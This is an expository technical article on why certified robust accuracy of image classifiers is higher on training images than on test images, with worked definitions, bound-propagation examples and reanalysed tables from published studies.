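# The generalisation gap in certified robust accuracy: why networks certify training points more often than new ones

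## What a robustness certificate guarantees, and what it leaves open for new inputs

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. In a photograph, the change can be too slight for a person to see. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter whose classification of an email may change when the sender removes one unimportant word. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the classifier's prediction at one given input. Researchers can train neural networks to make such proofs possible, but the proofs often succeed for nearly all the training images and for far fewer new ones.

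A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length of the change across all pixel values, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed in the chosen norm. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common $\ell_\infty$ radius is 8/255, about 0.031. For the $\ell_2$ norm, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

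### Four kinds of accuracy

Let $f$ be a classifier and $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ a set of inputs with their correct labels. Write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

$$\text{clean} = \frac1n\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

$$\text{robust}_\varepsilon = \frac1n\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon]$$

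$$\text{attack}_\varepsilon = \frac1n\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } f(A(x_i))=y_i]$$

$$\text{certified}_\varepsilon = \frac1n\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } V_\varepsilon(x_i)=1]$$

Here $A(x_i)$ is the altered input that an attack returns, at most $\varepsilon$ away from $x_i$. $V_\varepsilon$ is a verifier, a procedure that outputs 1 only when it has proved that the prediction is constant within $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$.

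Robust accuracy is the quantity people want, and it is the hardest of the four to obtain. Prach and Lampert (2024) note in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Researchers instead compute lower and upper bounds on it.

Attacks estimate robust accuracy from above. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, and pulls the result back whenever it is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original input. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, cite a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images whose accuracy fell from 87% to below 50% under 20 such steps. A failed attack doesn't prove that an input is robust, because a better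 attack may succeed. For that reason, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports its attack results as upper bounds on robust accuracy.

Verifiers approach it from below. A verifier is sound if a certificate always implies robustness, and complete if robustness always implies a certificate. The practical ones for large networks are sound and incomplete: they miss some robust points. At any single input, then, a certificate together with a correct prediction implies robustness, and robustness implies that every attack within $\varepsilon$ fails. Adding up over the inputs gives

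$$\text{certified}_\varepsilon \;\le\; \text{robust}_\varepsilon \;\le\; \text{attack}_\varepsilon \;\le\; \text{clean}.$$

The difference between attack accuracy and certified accuracy is the share of undecided points, where the attack finds no adversarial example but the verifier cannot prove that none exists. This holds only when both accuracies are measured for the same classifier, norm and radius.

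### Three families of certificate

Bound propagation starts from the whole set of allowed inputs around $x$ and computes lower and upper bounds on every neuron's value, layer by layer. At the last layer, this yields a lower bound on the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. If this bound is positive, the point has a certificate. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) uses a closely related method and trains the network on the resulting worst-case bound, which is called certified training. In its two-dimensional demonstration, the trained network provably assigns the correct class to every point within $\varepsilon$ of any training point.

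A second family of methods limits the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit change of its input. If a two-class network predicts the class from the sign of a score $g(x)$, and $g$ has Lipschitz constant at most $K$, then no perturbation shorter than $|g(x)|/K$ can change the prediction. Designers usually build each layer so that its constant is at most 1, and the certificate then takes no more computation than an ordinary prediction.

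Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote among the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. A larger majority gives a larger certified radius. Because the vote is estimated by sampling, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) draws 100,000 samples per image and limits that chance to 0.001 per image.

### Soundness at one input, frequency over many

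The proof behind a certificate uses only the classifier and the input, not the training set, so a certificate for a new image is as reliable as one for a training image. Under smoothing, both have the same small chance of being false, and the expected number of false certificates is at most ten in 10,000.

The guarantee can fail in practice because the proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) demonstrates this with a classifier built to exploit rounding. Standard smoothing certified all of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, regrouped into two classes, at $\ell_2$ radius 3, although each had an adversarial example within distance 1. This fault comes from the implementation and is unrelated to training.

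A certificate also doesn't show that the predicted label is correct. If the verifier certifies an incoming photograph at radius $\varepsilon$, and someone had already altered the picture by no more than $\varepsilon$, then the original would have received the same prediction. That prediction could still be wrong, and for new data nobody has the correct label to check it against.

How often certificates and correct predictions come together is a statistical question. Its target is a probability over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that generates the data,

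$$P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x)=y \text{ and } V_\varepsilon(x)=1\big].$$

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) uses the name astuteness for the corresponding probability with true robustness in place of the certificate. Certified accuracy on test images is a fair estimate of the probability above, because those images played no part in choosing $f$. If the true value is 70%, the standard error is under half a percentage point with 10,000 test images and about two points with 500. Training images don't give a fair estimate, because certified training chooses the network's parameters to make the proofs succeed on those images.

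A network can reach 100% certified accuracy on its training set just by storing the images. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that a simple two-layer network, with a number of hidden units proportional to the number of training points, can be certifiably correct at all of them if images of different classes lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. The network stores the training images and compares a new input's distance to the nearest one in each class. CIFAR-10 meets the condition, since Yang and colleagues measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between training images of different classes at 0.212, and $2\varepsilon$ is about 0.063. So a network with perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set exists, but this gives no information about how many new photographs a verifier could certify.

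### How far a training certificate reaches

Suppose $f$ is constant within distance $R$ of a training point $x$, and a test point $x'$ lies at distance $r<R$ from it. Take any $z$ within $R-r$ of $x'$. By the triangle inequality

$$\|z-x\| \le \|z-x'\| + \|x'-x\| \le (R-r)+r = R,$$

so $z$ gets the same prediction as $x$. The test point thus inherits the prediction and a radius of $R-r$. Once $r$ exceeds $R$ it inherits nothing, even if the network happens to give both points the same label. For the test point to inherit the full radius $\varepsilon$, the training point must be robust out to $\varepsilon+r$.

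An experiment by Zhang, Chen and colleagues illustrates this arithmetic. They took a network with certified training at $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.1 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They slightly changed the contrast and brightness of the test images, replacing each pixel value $x$ (from −0.5 to 0.5) with $\alpha x+\beta$, and attacked the results. The second column below is calculated from $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the third shows how much of a certificate's radius of 0.1 at the unaltered image would remain.

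| Altered pixel value | Largest pixel change $r$ | $0.1-r$ | Clean accuracy | Attacks succeeding within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ (unaltered) | 0 | 0.1 | 97.5% | 2.15% |
| $0.95x$ | 0.025 | 0.075 | 97.5% | 5.55% |
| $0.95x+0.025$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 97.5% | 28.5% |
| $0.9x$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 97.5% | 30.1% |
| $0.9x+0.05$ | 0.1 | 0 | 97.4% | 86.35% |

The predictions hold under every alteration, but robustness is lost, and the two alterations with equal $r$ reduce it by about the same amount. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the result to the images moving into regions with little training data. The two explanations are compatible, because the inequality only allows robustness to be lost, and something about the network must cause the loss.

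Real test images lie much further from the training set than these altered digits do from their originals. In *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, Maciazek and Allison (2025) computed the distance from each held-out CIFAR-10 image to its nearest training image of any class. The mean squared difference per pixel value averaged 0.1284 on a scale from −1 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is 0.0321, which over 3,072 values gives a root-mean-square $\ell_2$ distance of about 9.9. This is 70 times the radius 36/255 and 23 times the radius 108/255. Smoothing papers report results at larger radii. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) lists radii up to 2.25, which is still less than a quarter of the typical distance, and its best networks reach a certified accuracy of only 17% at that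 radius.

The same measurement also gives a lower bound on the typical $\ell_\infty$ distance to the nearest training image. The largest pixel difference between two images is never smaller than the root-mean-square difference, so this distance is at least 0.18, nearly six times 8/255. Larger certificates at the training points could not always cover such distances, because the certified balls of two correctly classified images from different classes cannot overlap. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that the closest two images from different classes in a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images are 3.61 apart in $\ell_2$. If both are classified correctly, at least one has a certified radius of no more than about 1.8.

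These are averages and extremes, and some test images are closer to a training image. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) examines near-duplicates of training images in the CIFAR test sets, and a training image's certificate might cover a few of them. But images that look alike can be far apart in norm. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) shows that shifting a cropped CIFAR-10 training image by two pixels, which hardly changes its appearance, can make a different picture its nearest training image in Euclidean distance.

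Adding training points until they cover the input space is impractical as a general remedy. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, proved that training in balls around the data uses samples inefficiently, and *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) adds that, at realistic training-set sizes, such balls cover almost none of the region around the data in which robustness matters. Prach and Lampert show that if some classifier is robust at $\ell_\infty$ radius $\delta$ on inputs with $d$ values between 0 and 1, then $37\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^d$ training points are enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to reach an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius $\delta/2$. For CIFAR-10's dimensions and a final radius of 8/255, this is roughly $10^{3700}$ points. The bound allows for data anywhere in the cube $[0,1]^d$, and photographs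 occupy a tiny part of it, so the number actually needed is presumably far smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

Yet verifiers certify many test images. The 256-million-parameter network of Hu and colleagues, trained without extra data, has a clean accuracy of 85.0% on CIFAR-10 and certified accuracies of 73.2%, 58.8% and 43.3% at the three radii. Hardly any of those certificates can follow from a certificate at a training image. They exist because the network's learned scores keep a sufficient margin far from the training points, a form of generalisation that the training certificates do not guarantee. A verifier can guarantee robustness at each test image that passes, but there is no assurance in advance of how many will pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that certified defences cannot practically guarantee non-trivial robustness on test data.

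### The two gaps

The clean gap is clean accuracy on the training points minus clean accuracy on the test points. The certified gap is the same difference for certified accuracy, at one radius and with one verifier:

$$\text{certified gap}_\varepsilon = \text{certified}_\varepsilon(\text{train}) - \text{certified}_\varepsilon(\text{test}).$$

The gap in certified accuracy between training and test points can differ from the gap in true robust accuracy. A network may be robust at many new images where the verifier fails to prove it, and if undecided points are more common among test images than among training images, the certified gap overstates the true gap. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so the true gap is at least certified training accuracy minus test accuracy under attack, and at most training accuracy under attack minus certified test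 accuracy.

Certified accuracy on the test set matters most to anyone deploying a classifier, because the classifier will be used on new inputs, whereas the training images already have labels. Research papers also give priority to the test figure. *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation* (2020) defines certified accuracy as a fraction of test examples, so the term doesn't cover the training figure. The main results of Hu and colleagues list clean and certified accuracy for each network, with no column for the training set.

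Under smoothing, the computation required is another reason certified accuracy on the training set goes unreported. At 100,000 samples per image, certifying the CIFAR-10 test set takes a billion passes through the network, and the training set would take five billion more. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* certified only 500 test images. Lipschitz certificates take almost no extra computation, so for those networks the training-set figure is left out by habit.

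## How the certified gap is measured and how it compares with the clean gap

A point counts against certified accuracy if the network misclassifies it, if an attack changes its correct prediction, or if no attack succeeds but the verifier cannot prove the point robust. Running an attack alongside the verifier on both the training and test points shows how much each kind of failure contributes to the certified gap.

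### An exact split

On any set of points, let $b$ be the share that the network classifies correctly but the attack breaks, and let $u$ be the undecided share. From the definitions,

$$b = \text{clean} - \text{attack}, \qquad u = \text{attack} - \text{certified},$$

so certified accuracy equals $\text{clean} - b - u$. Subtracting the test version of this equation from the training version gives

$$\text{certified gap} = \text{clean gap} + \underbrace{(b_{\text{test}} - b_{\text{train}})}_{\text{attack term}} + \underbrace{(u_{\text{test}} - u_{\text{train}})}_{\text{undecided term}}.$$

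This identity holds for any network, provided the attack and the verifier use the same norm and radius. The attack term and the undecided term can each be negative.

Some points in the undecided term are robust, but the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it. Others have adversarial examples that the attack did not find. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues warn in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) that even a strong suite of attacks may substantially underestimate the share of inputs with adversarial examples. A better attack would move points from the undecided term to the attack term without changing the certified gap, whereas a better verifier would change the gap. Determining which undecided points are robust usually takes too much computation for large networks, but it is easy for some restricted sets of perturbations. De Bartolomeis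 and colleagues constructed such a set by allowing changes only along a limited number of fixed directions, so that a search along each line determines whether a point is robust.

### Three certified networks on Yale Face

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, published every accuracy that the split requires. They needed figures for both the training and test sets because they were studying membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training set. One of their datasets, Yale Face, has 2,414 usable greyscale photographs of 38 people, all in the same frontal pose under different lighting. They trained on 50 images of each person (1,900 in total) and tested on the remaining 514, so the test images show the same people as the training images, but in different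 light. An ordinary network has a clean accuracy of 100% on the training images and 98.25% on the test images.

Song and colleagues applied three kinds of certified training at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a single interval for each neuron. The dual method is the convex-polytope approach, which obtains its worst-case bound from a relaxed optimisation problem. Abstract interpretation encloses the neurons' possible values in a geometric shape, the simplest being an interval. Song and colleagues verified each network with the technique they had used to train it, and attacked it with PGD. The table lists each pair of accuracies as training then test, in per cent. The last four columns are calculated from these accuracies, in percentage points, and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

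| Training method | Clean | Attack (PGD) | Certified | Certified gap | Clean gap | Attack term | Undecided term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 99.16 / 85.80 | 94.42 / 69.68 | 89.58 / 36.77 | 52.8 | 13.4 | 11.4 | 28.1 |
| Dual method | 98.89 / 92.80 | 98.53 / 83.66 | 96.37 / 68.87 | 27.5 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 12.6 |
| Abstract interpretation | 99.26 / 83.27 | 85.68 / 50.39 | 43.32 / 18.09 | 25.2 | 16.0 | 19.3 | −10.1 |

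The IBP network's certified gap is about four times its clean gap, and undecided points account for more than half of the certified gap. Only 4.8% of the training images are undecided, compared with 32.9% of the test images. Evidently, certified training makes the bounds tight at the training images, but they are often loose for the same people's faces in other light.

The dual method produced smaller terms throughout and the best certified test accuracy. The comparison is slightly uneven, because Song and colleagues had to enlarge the filters in some layers and pad the images to make the method's calculations work. They checked that ordinary networks performed about as well with these changes as without them.

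For abstract interpretation, the undecided term is negative because only images that survive the attack can be undecided, and far fewer test images than training images survive. In all three networks, the verifier still certifies a smaller share of the surviving test images than of the surviving training images. The training and test rates are 51% and 36% for abstract interpretation, 95% and 53% for the IBP network, and 98% and 82% for the dual method.

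Since true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and attack accuracy, the table also gives bounds on the true robust gap. For the IBP network, the gap on these images is at least 89.58 − 69.68 = 19.9 points and at most 94.42 − 36.77 = 57.7 points. For the dual method, it is between 12.7 and 29.7 points. Both lower bounds exceed the clean gap, so in these two networks robustness generalises worse than clean accuracy, regardless of how many undecided points are truly robust. For abstract interpretation, the bounds are −7.1 and 67.6 points, which are too far apart to support any conclusion.

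Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in adversarial training, which trains on attacked images and involves no verifier. They measured nine networks, covering three training methods on each of three datasets, and in all nine the gap in attack accuracy exceeded the clean gap, by between 5 and 37 points. The largest difference comes from a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255. Its clean accuracy falls from 99.99% on the training set to 87.25% on the test set, and its attack accuracy falls from 96.08% to 46.61%. When they repeated the training at smaller radii, the gap in attack accuracy was 29.9 points at 4/255 and 17.8 points at 2/255.

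In another experiment with the same CIFAR-10 architecture, they varied the share of training images they attacked and left the rest unaltered. Raising that share from half to all of the images increased attack accuracy from 75.85% to 96.08% on the training set, but only from 43.23% to 46.61% on the test set, so most of the added robustness did not carry over to new images.

### Networks that cannot certify their training set

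The same three certified methods gave very different results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test pictures of clothing in ten classes. The $\ell_\infty$ radius was 0.1.

| Training method | Clean | Attack (PGD) | Certified | Certified gap | Clean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 89.85 / 86.26 | 82.60 / 78.44 | 79.20 / 74.17 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Dual method | 75.13 / 74.29 | 65.77 / 65.36 | 61.77 / 61.45 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
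| Abstract interpretation | 86.44 / 85.47 | 74.12 / 73.28 | 69.69 / 68.89 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

These networks underfit. None reaches 90% clean accuracy even on its training images, whereas an ordinary network reaches 100%. Song and colleagues attribute this to the verified loss, which is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. To minimise it, a network must also perform well on points outside the perturbation ball, and this takes more capacity than adversarial training does. A larger network does not always help, since its bounds may be looser. When Song and colleagues gradually widened the IBP network for Yale Face, its certified training accuracy rose and then fell.

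A small certified gap therefore doesn't show that a network is good. On Fashion-MNIST, the dual method has the smallest gap and the lowest certified test accuracy, while IBP has the largest gap and the highest accuracy. A gap can also shrink because training accuracy falls while test accuracy rises. Song and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST that keeps the network's outputs on attacked images statistically close to those on clean ones. The gap in attack accuracy fell from 28.9 to 2.9 points. About 15 points of that reduction came from lower training accuracy and 11 from higher test accuracy, and only the rise in test accuracy benefits users of the classifier.

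Underfitting was also a problem in the CIFAR-10 experiments. A network trained with the dual method on the full dataset at $\ell_\infty$ radius 2/255 had a training accuracy below 70%. Song and colleagues therefore trained a small network on 10,000 of the images, a fifth of the training set, and raised the radius step by step. Each row below describes a separately trained network.

| Radius ($\times$ 1/255) | Certified (train / test) | Certified gap | Clean gap | Attack term | Undecided term |
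|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.99 / 68.18 | 31.8 | 26.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 99.97 / 60.89 | 39.1 | 30.7 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.75 | 99.85 / 54.71 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 98.61 / 50.74 | 47.9 | 35.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 1.25 | 95.36 / 46.70 | 48.7 | 36.7 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| 1.5 | 90.19 / 44.23 | 46.0 | 35.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |

Here the clean gap makes up about 75% to 85% of the certified gap, depending on the radius. With so few training images, even an ordinary network has a clean gap of 28 points. The certified gap grows up to radius 1.25/255 and then shrinks, but only because certified accuracy falls faster on the training set than on the test set between the last two rows. The largest of the six radii is less than a fifth of the usual 8/255.

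Across these datasets, the certified gap tends to exceed the clean gap when the network can certify its training set, and it can be smaller when the network cannot. Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Rearranging the split gives

$$\text{certified gap} - \text{clean gap} = (\text{clean}-\text{certified})_{\text{test}} - (\text{clean}-\text{certified})_{\text{train}}.$$

If the verifier certifies every training point, the training bracket is zero. The test bracket is never negative, so the certified gap is then at least as large as the clean gap. The certified gap cannot exceed certified training accuracy, so abstract interpretation on Yale Face could not have had a gap above 43.3 points. The two gaps are equal at radius zero. When the radius is so large that the verifier certifies nothing, the certified gap is zero, so a gap that grows with the radius must eventually shrink.

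The certified gap exceeds the clean gap by 39 points for IBP on Yale Face and by 5 points for the smallest radius on CIFAR-10. Both networks have high certified accuracy on their training images, so arithmetic does not determine the size of the excess.

### Later measurements

These networks date from 2019, and certified training has since improved. Prach and Lampert are among the few later researchers to report certified accuracy on both the training and test sets. Their CIFAR-10 network with a limited Lipschitz constant has a certified accuracy of 93% on the training set and 62% on the test set at $\ell_2$ radius 36/255, a gap of 31 points. The same table lists clean accuracies of 100% and 94% for a separate, ordinary network, so they can't be used to calculate the certified network's clean gap.

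Prach and Lampert also trained on altered versions of CIFAR-10 that kept only some of its principal components, which are directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. An ordinary network still reached a test accuracy of 85% on components 513 to 3,072, which carry about 2% of the variance. The certified network reached a certified accuracy of only 9% on both the training and test sets, so its certified gap was zero because it had learned almost nothing that a verifier could certify.

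With just the first 16 components, certified accuracy was 64% on the training set and 31% on the test set. The training figure rose to 97% without augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping, flipping and partly blanking the training images. Comparisons of certified gaps between papers therefore need to account for augmentation.

Papers on certified accuracy may also use "generalisation gap" to mean the clean gap. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), for example, defines it as the difference between training and test accuracy on clean data, at the best epoch.

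Some results are hard to interpret without certified accuracy on the training set. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 network from 64 to 256 million parameters, clean test accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, while certified test accuracy at radius 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. They describe such a fall as robust overfitting and attribute it to the small size of the dataset. If they are right, certified training accuracy should have held steady or risen. If the larger network had instead become more accurate on clean images by becoming less robust, certified training accuracy should have fallen too. Adding generated images to the training set raised the larger network's certified test accuracy at that radius to 54.9%. This is consistent with overfitting, although more data could also help a network that did not overfit.

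The undecided term cannot exceed the undecided share of the test set, so test figures alone give an upper limit for it. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists an IBP network for CIFAR-10 with an attack accuracy of 35.4% and a certified accuracy of 35.3% at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255, which limits the term to 0.1 points. For a network from a later certified-training method, SABR, the corresponding accuracies at radius 2/255 are 65.8% and 62.6%, which limits the term to 3.2 points. Any large certified gap in these networks would have to come from misclassified test images and successful attacks. Loose bounds can add very little, though they may have caused much of the gap in the 2019 IBP network for Yale Face. The CIFAR-10 IBP network's small undecided share comes with a clean accuracy of only 48.9%.

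Such subtractions are valid only when both accuracies are measured in the same norm. The same table includes a Lipschitz network with an attack accuracy of 68.8% and a certified accuracy of 70.6%. The certified figure can be higher because the attack used $\ell_\infty$ radius 2/255, while the certificate covers $\ell_2$ radius 36/255. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 2/255 produces a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 111/255, far outside the certified ball.

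### Sampling error, selection and seeds

For a given network, certified accuracy on the training set is an exact count, so the sampling error in the gap comes from the test set. If the true certified accuracy is $p$ and the test set has $n$ points, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the IBP network on Yale Face this is 2.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the certified gap of 52.8 points is about 49 to 57. On Fashion-MNIST the standard error is just under half a point, so the gaps of 0.3 and 0.8 points are within two standard errors of zero.

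A precise estimate still applies only to inputs like those in the test set. *CTBENCH* (2024) evaluated certified networks on MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with added corruptions such as stripes and brightness changes. The networks' ranking by certified accuracy did not correlate strongly with how well they kept their clean accuracy on the corrupted images.

Selecting networks by their test results also makes the certified gap look smaller than it is, because it raises the test figure. Suppose a researcher trains ten equally good networks, certifies each on the same test set and reports the best. If the errors were independent, the reported figure would on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. For a true certified accuracy of 60%, this is 7.5 points with 100 test images and 0.75 points with 10,000. The actual bias is smaller, because the networks tend to succeed and fail on the same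 images. Prach and Lampert avoided this bias in their choice of learning rate by basing it on certified accuracy on a separate validation set.

Two training runs with identical data and settings produce different networks if they start from different random seeds. Le and Cao (2026) measured how much this matters in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. They then ran a leading verifier on the first 100 test images of each dataset, with a limit of five minutes per image. They counted an image as certified if the verifier proved that the network's prediction was constant, even if the prediction was wrong.

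On MNIST, at $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between seeds. On the Mars images, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius. Clean accuracy varied by only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars. However, Le and Cao stopped each training run once its test accuracy reached a fixed threshold, which forces the clean accuracies to be similar and exaggerates the difference in variation between clean and certified accuracy.

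The MNIST figure also depends on the radius. The average share of certified images fell from 81.6% at radius 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. At that rate, a difference of roughly 0.001 in the radius that two networks can withstand is enough to produce a spread of 29 points. Le and Cao also trained their networks with an ordinary loss, so the spread may be quite different under certified training.

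They then split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST the same seeds did well on both, with correlations between 0.966 and 0.989 at the three radii. On Mars the correlations ranged from 0.311 to 0.834. With ten seeds, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.4 to 0.8 for the lowest Mars correlation and about 0.86 to 0.99 for the lowest MNIST one. Sampling error probably explains part of the difference, because each half has only 50 images and its standard error can reach 7 points. That is small compared with the MNIST spread but about as large as most of the Mars spreads.

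Le and Cao argue that picking the best seed after verification is unsound because it amounts to tuning the seed on the test set. That is a good reason not to report the selected network's score on the same images. It is still reasonable to use that network, since a certificate applies to a particular network, but fairly estimating its certified accuracy requires fresh test images. The estimate would probably stay high on MNIST, while on Mars much of the network's advantage might disappear.

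Le and Cao also compared the spread between seeds with the improvements claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvements were 9.85 and 8.5 points, both below the highest standard deviations on MNIST and Mars. Because the training differed, this does not show that the improvements are due to chance, but it is a good reason to repeat such experiments with several seeds. It would also help to measure the certified gap with several seeds, because the tables of Song and colleagues and of Prach and Lampert give a single figure for each setting, so they don't show how much the gap varies from seed to seed.

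## Networks trained with bound propagation

The IBP network for Yale Face left 4.8% of its training images and 32.9% of its test images undecided. Following the calculation through a network helps explain how bounds can be tight at one input and loose at another.

### From the input box to the training loss

IBP tracks a box that contains every value the neurons can take. At the input, the centre of the box is the image itself, $c=x$, and its radius is $r=\varepsilon$ in every coordinate. A linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns these into

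$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The new radius adds up the largest change that each input coordinate could cause.

The bounds on each neuron are then $l=c'-r'$ and $u=c'+r'$. ReLU, the usual activation function, replaces negative values with zero. It never decreases as its input grows, so its output range is $[\text{ReLU}(l),\text{ReLU}(u)]$. The midpoint and half-width of this range are the centre and radius for the next layer.

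At the last layer, the calculation needs the smallest possible margin over each wrong class. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, merge the subtraction of the two scores into the final linear layer. If $w_i$ is the true class's weight vector minus that of class $i$, and $\beta_i$ is the same difference between the biases, the worst-case margin is at least

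$$m_i = w_i\cdot c + \beta_i - |w_i|\cdot r.$$

The point has a certificate if every $m_i$ is positive. The training loss is the usual cross-entropy, calculated from these bounds instead of the actual margins:

$$L_{\text{IBP}} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{-m_i}\Big).$$

Because each $m_i$ is at or below the true worst-case margin, this loss is at or above the true worst-case loss. Minimising it at the full radius from the start is unstable, so the original method raised the radius from zero over hundreds of passes through the data while shifting weight from the clean loss to the IBP loss (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*).

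### The same function, certified at one point and not at another

Consider a network with one input and two identical hidden neurons,

$$f(x) = 0.5 + \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x).$$

It equals 0.5 everywhere. Suppose that a positive output means class A, so the network is perfectly robust, and let the radius be 0.3.

At $x=-1$, the input range is $[-1.3,-0.7]$. Both neurons output zero, and IBP gives exactly 0.5 for $f$. At $x=1$, the input range is $[0.7,1.3]$, and each neuron has the same output range. IBP doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same $x$, so its bounds include the case where one outputs 0.7 and the other outputs 1.3. The resulting bounds on $f$ are $[-0.1,1.1]$, and the point is not certified.

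Training can remove this looseness, but only where there is data. If both ReLU terms are multiplied by a common weight $a$, the function still equals 0.5 everywhere, but the lower bound at $x=1$ becomes $0.5-0.6a$. Training on a point of class A at $x=1$ would reduce $a$, and the certificate would succeed once $a$ fell below 5/6. The bound at $x=-1$ doesn't depend on $a$, so if all the training points were near $-1$, training would leave $a$ at 1 and a test point at $x=1$ would stay undecided. The network would then have a generalisation gap in certified accuracy but none in clean or robust accuracy.

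In a real network, most weights affect many inputs, so tighter bounds at the training images should partly carry over to similar test images. The undecided shares on Yale Face suggest that much of the tightness doesn't carry over. This evidence is indirect, because some of the undecided test images may have adversarial examples that the attack missed. A direct test would compare how tight the same network's bounds are on training and test images. *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, gives lower and upper estimates of the share of each network's neurons that can switch on or off within the input box, but it doesn't report them separately for training and test images.

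### Linear relaxations and the dual method

Methods with tighter bounds keep track of how neurons depend on shared inputs. They enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input $z$ is positive throughout its range, ReLU is simply $z$, and if it is negative throughout, ReLU is zero, so the enclosure is exact in both cases. A neuron is unstable if its range $[l,u]$ includes both signs. Then one valid choice of lines is

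$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

The table applies intervals and these lines to the example.

| Input $x$ | Range of $x$ | Interval bounds on $f$ | Linear bounds on $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | [−1.3, −0.7] | [0.5, 0.5] | [0.5, 0.5] |
| 0 | [−0.3, 0.3] | [0.2, 0.8] | [0.35, 0.65] |
| 1 | [0.7, 1.3] | [−0.1, 1.1] | [0.5, 0.5] |

At $x=1$ both neurons are stable, and the linear method cancels them exactly. It is loose only at $x=0$, where they are unstable. De Bartolomeis and colleagues accordingly use the number of unstable neurons to indicate how loose a relaxation is. This count can be misleading for interval bounds, which are loosest at $x=1$, where no neuron is unstable.

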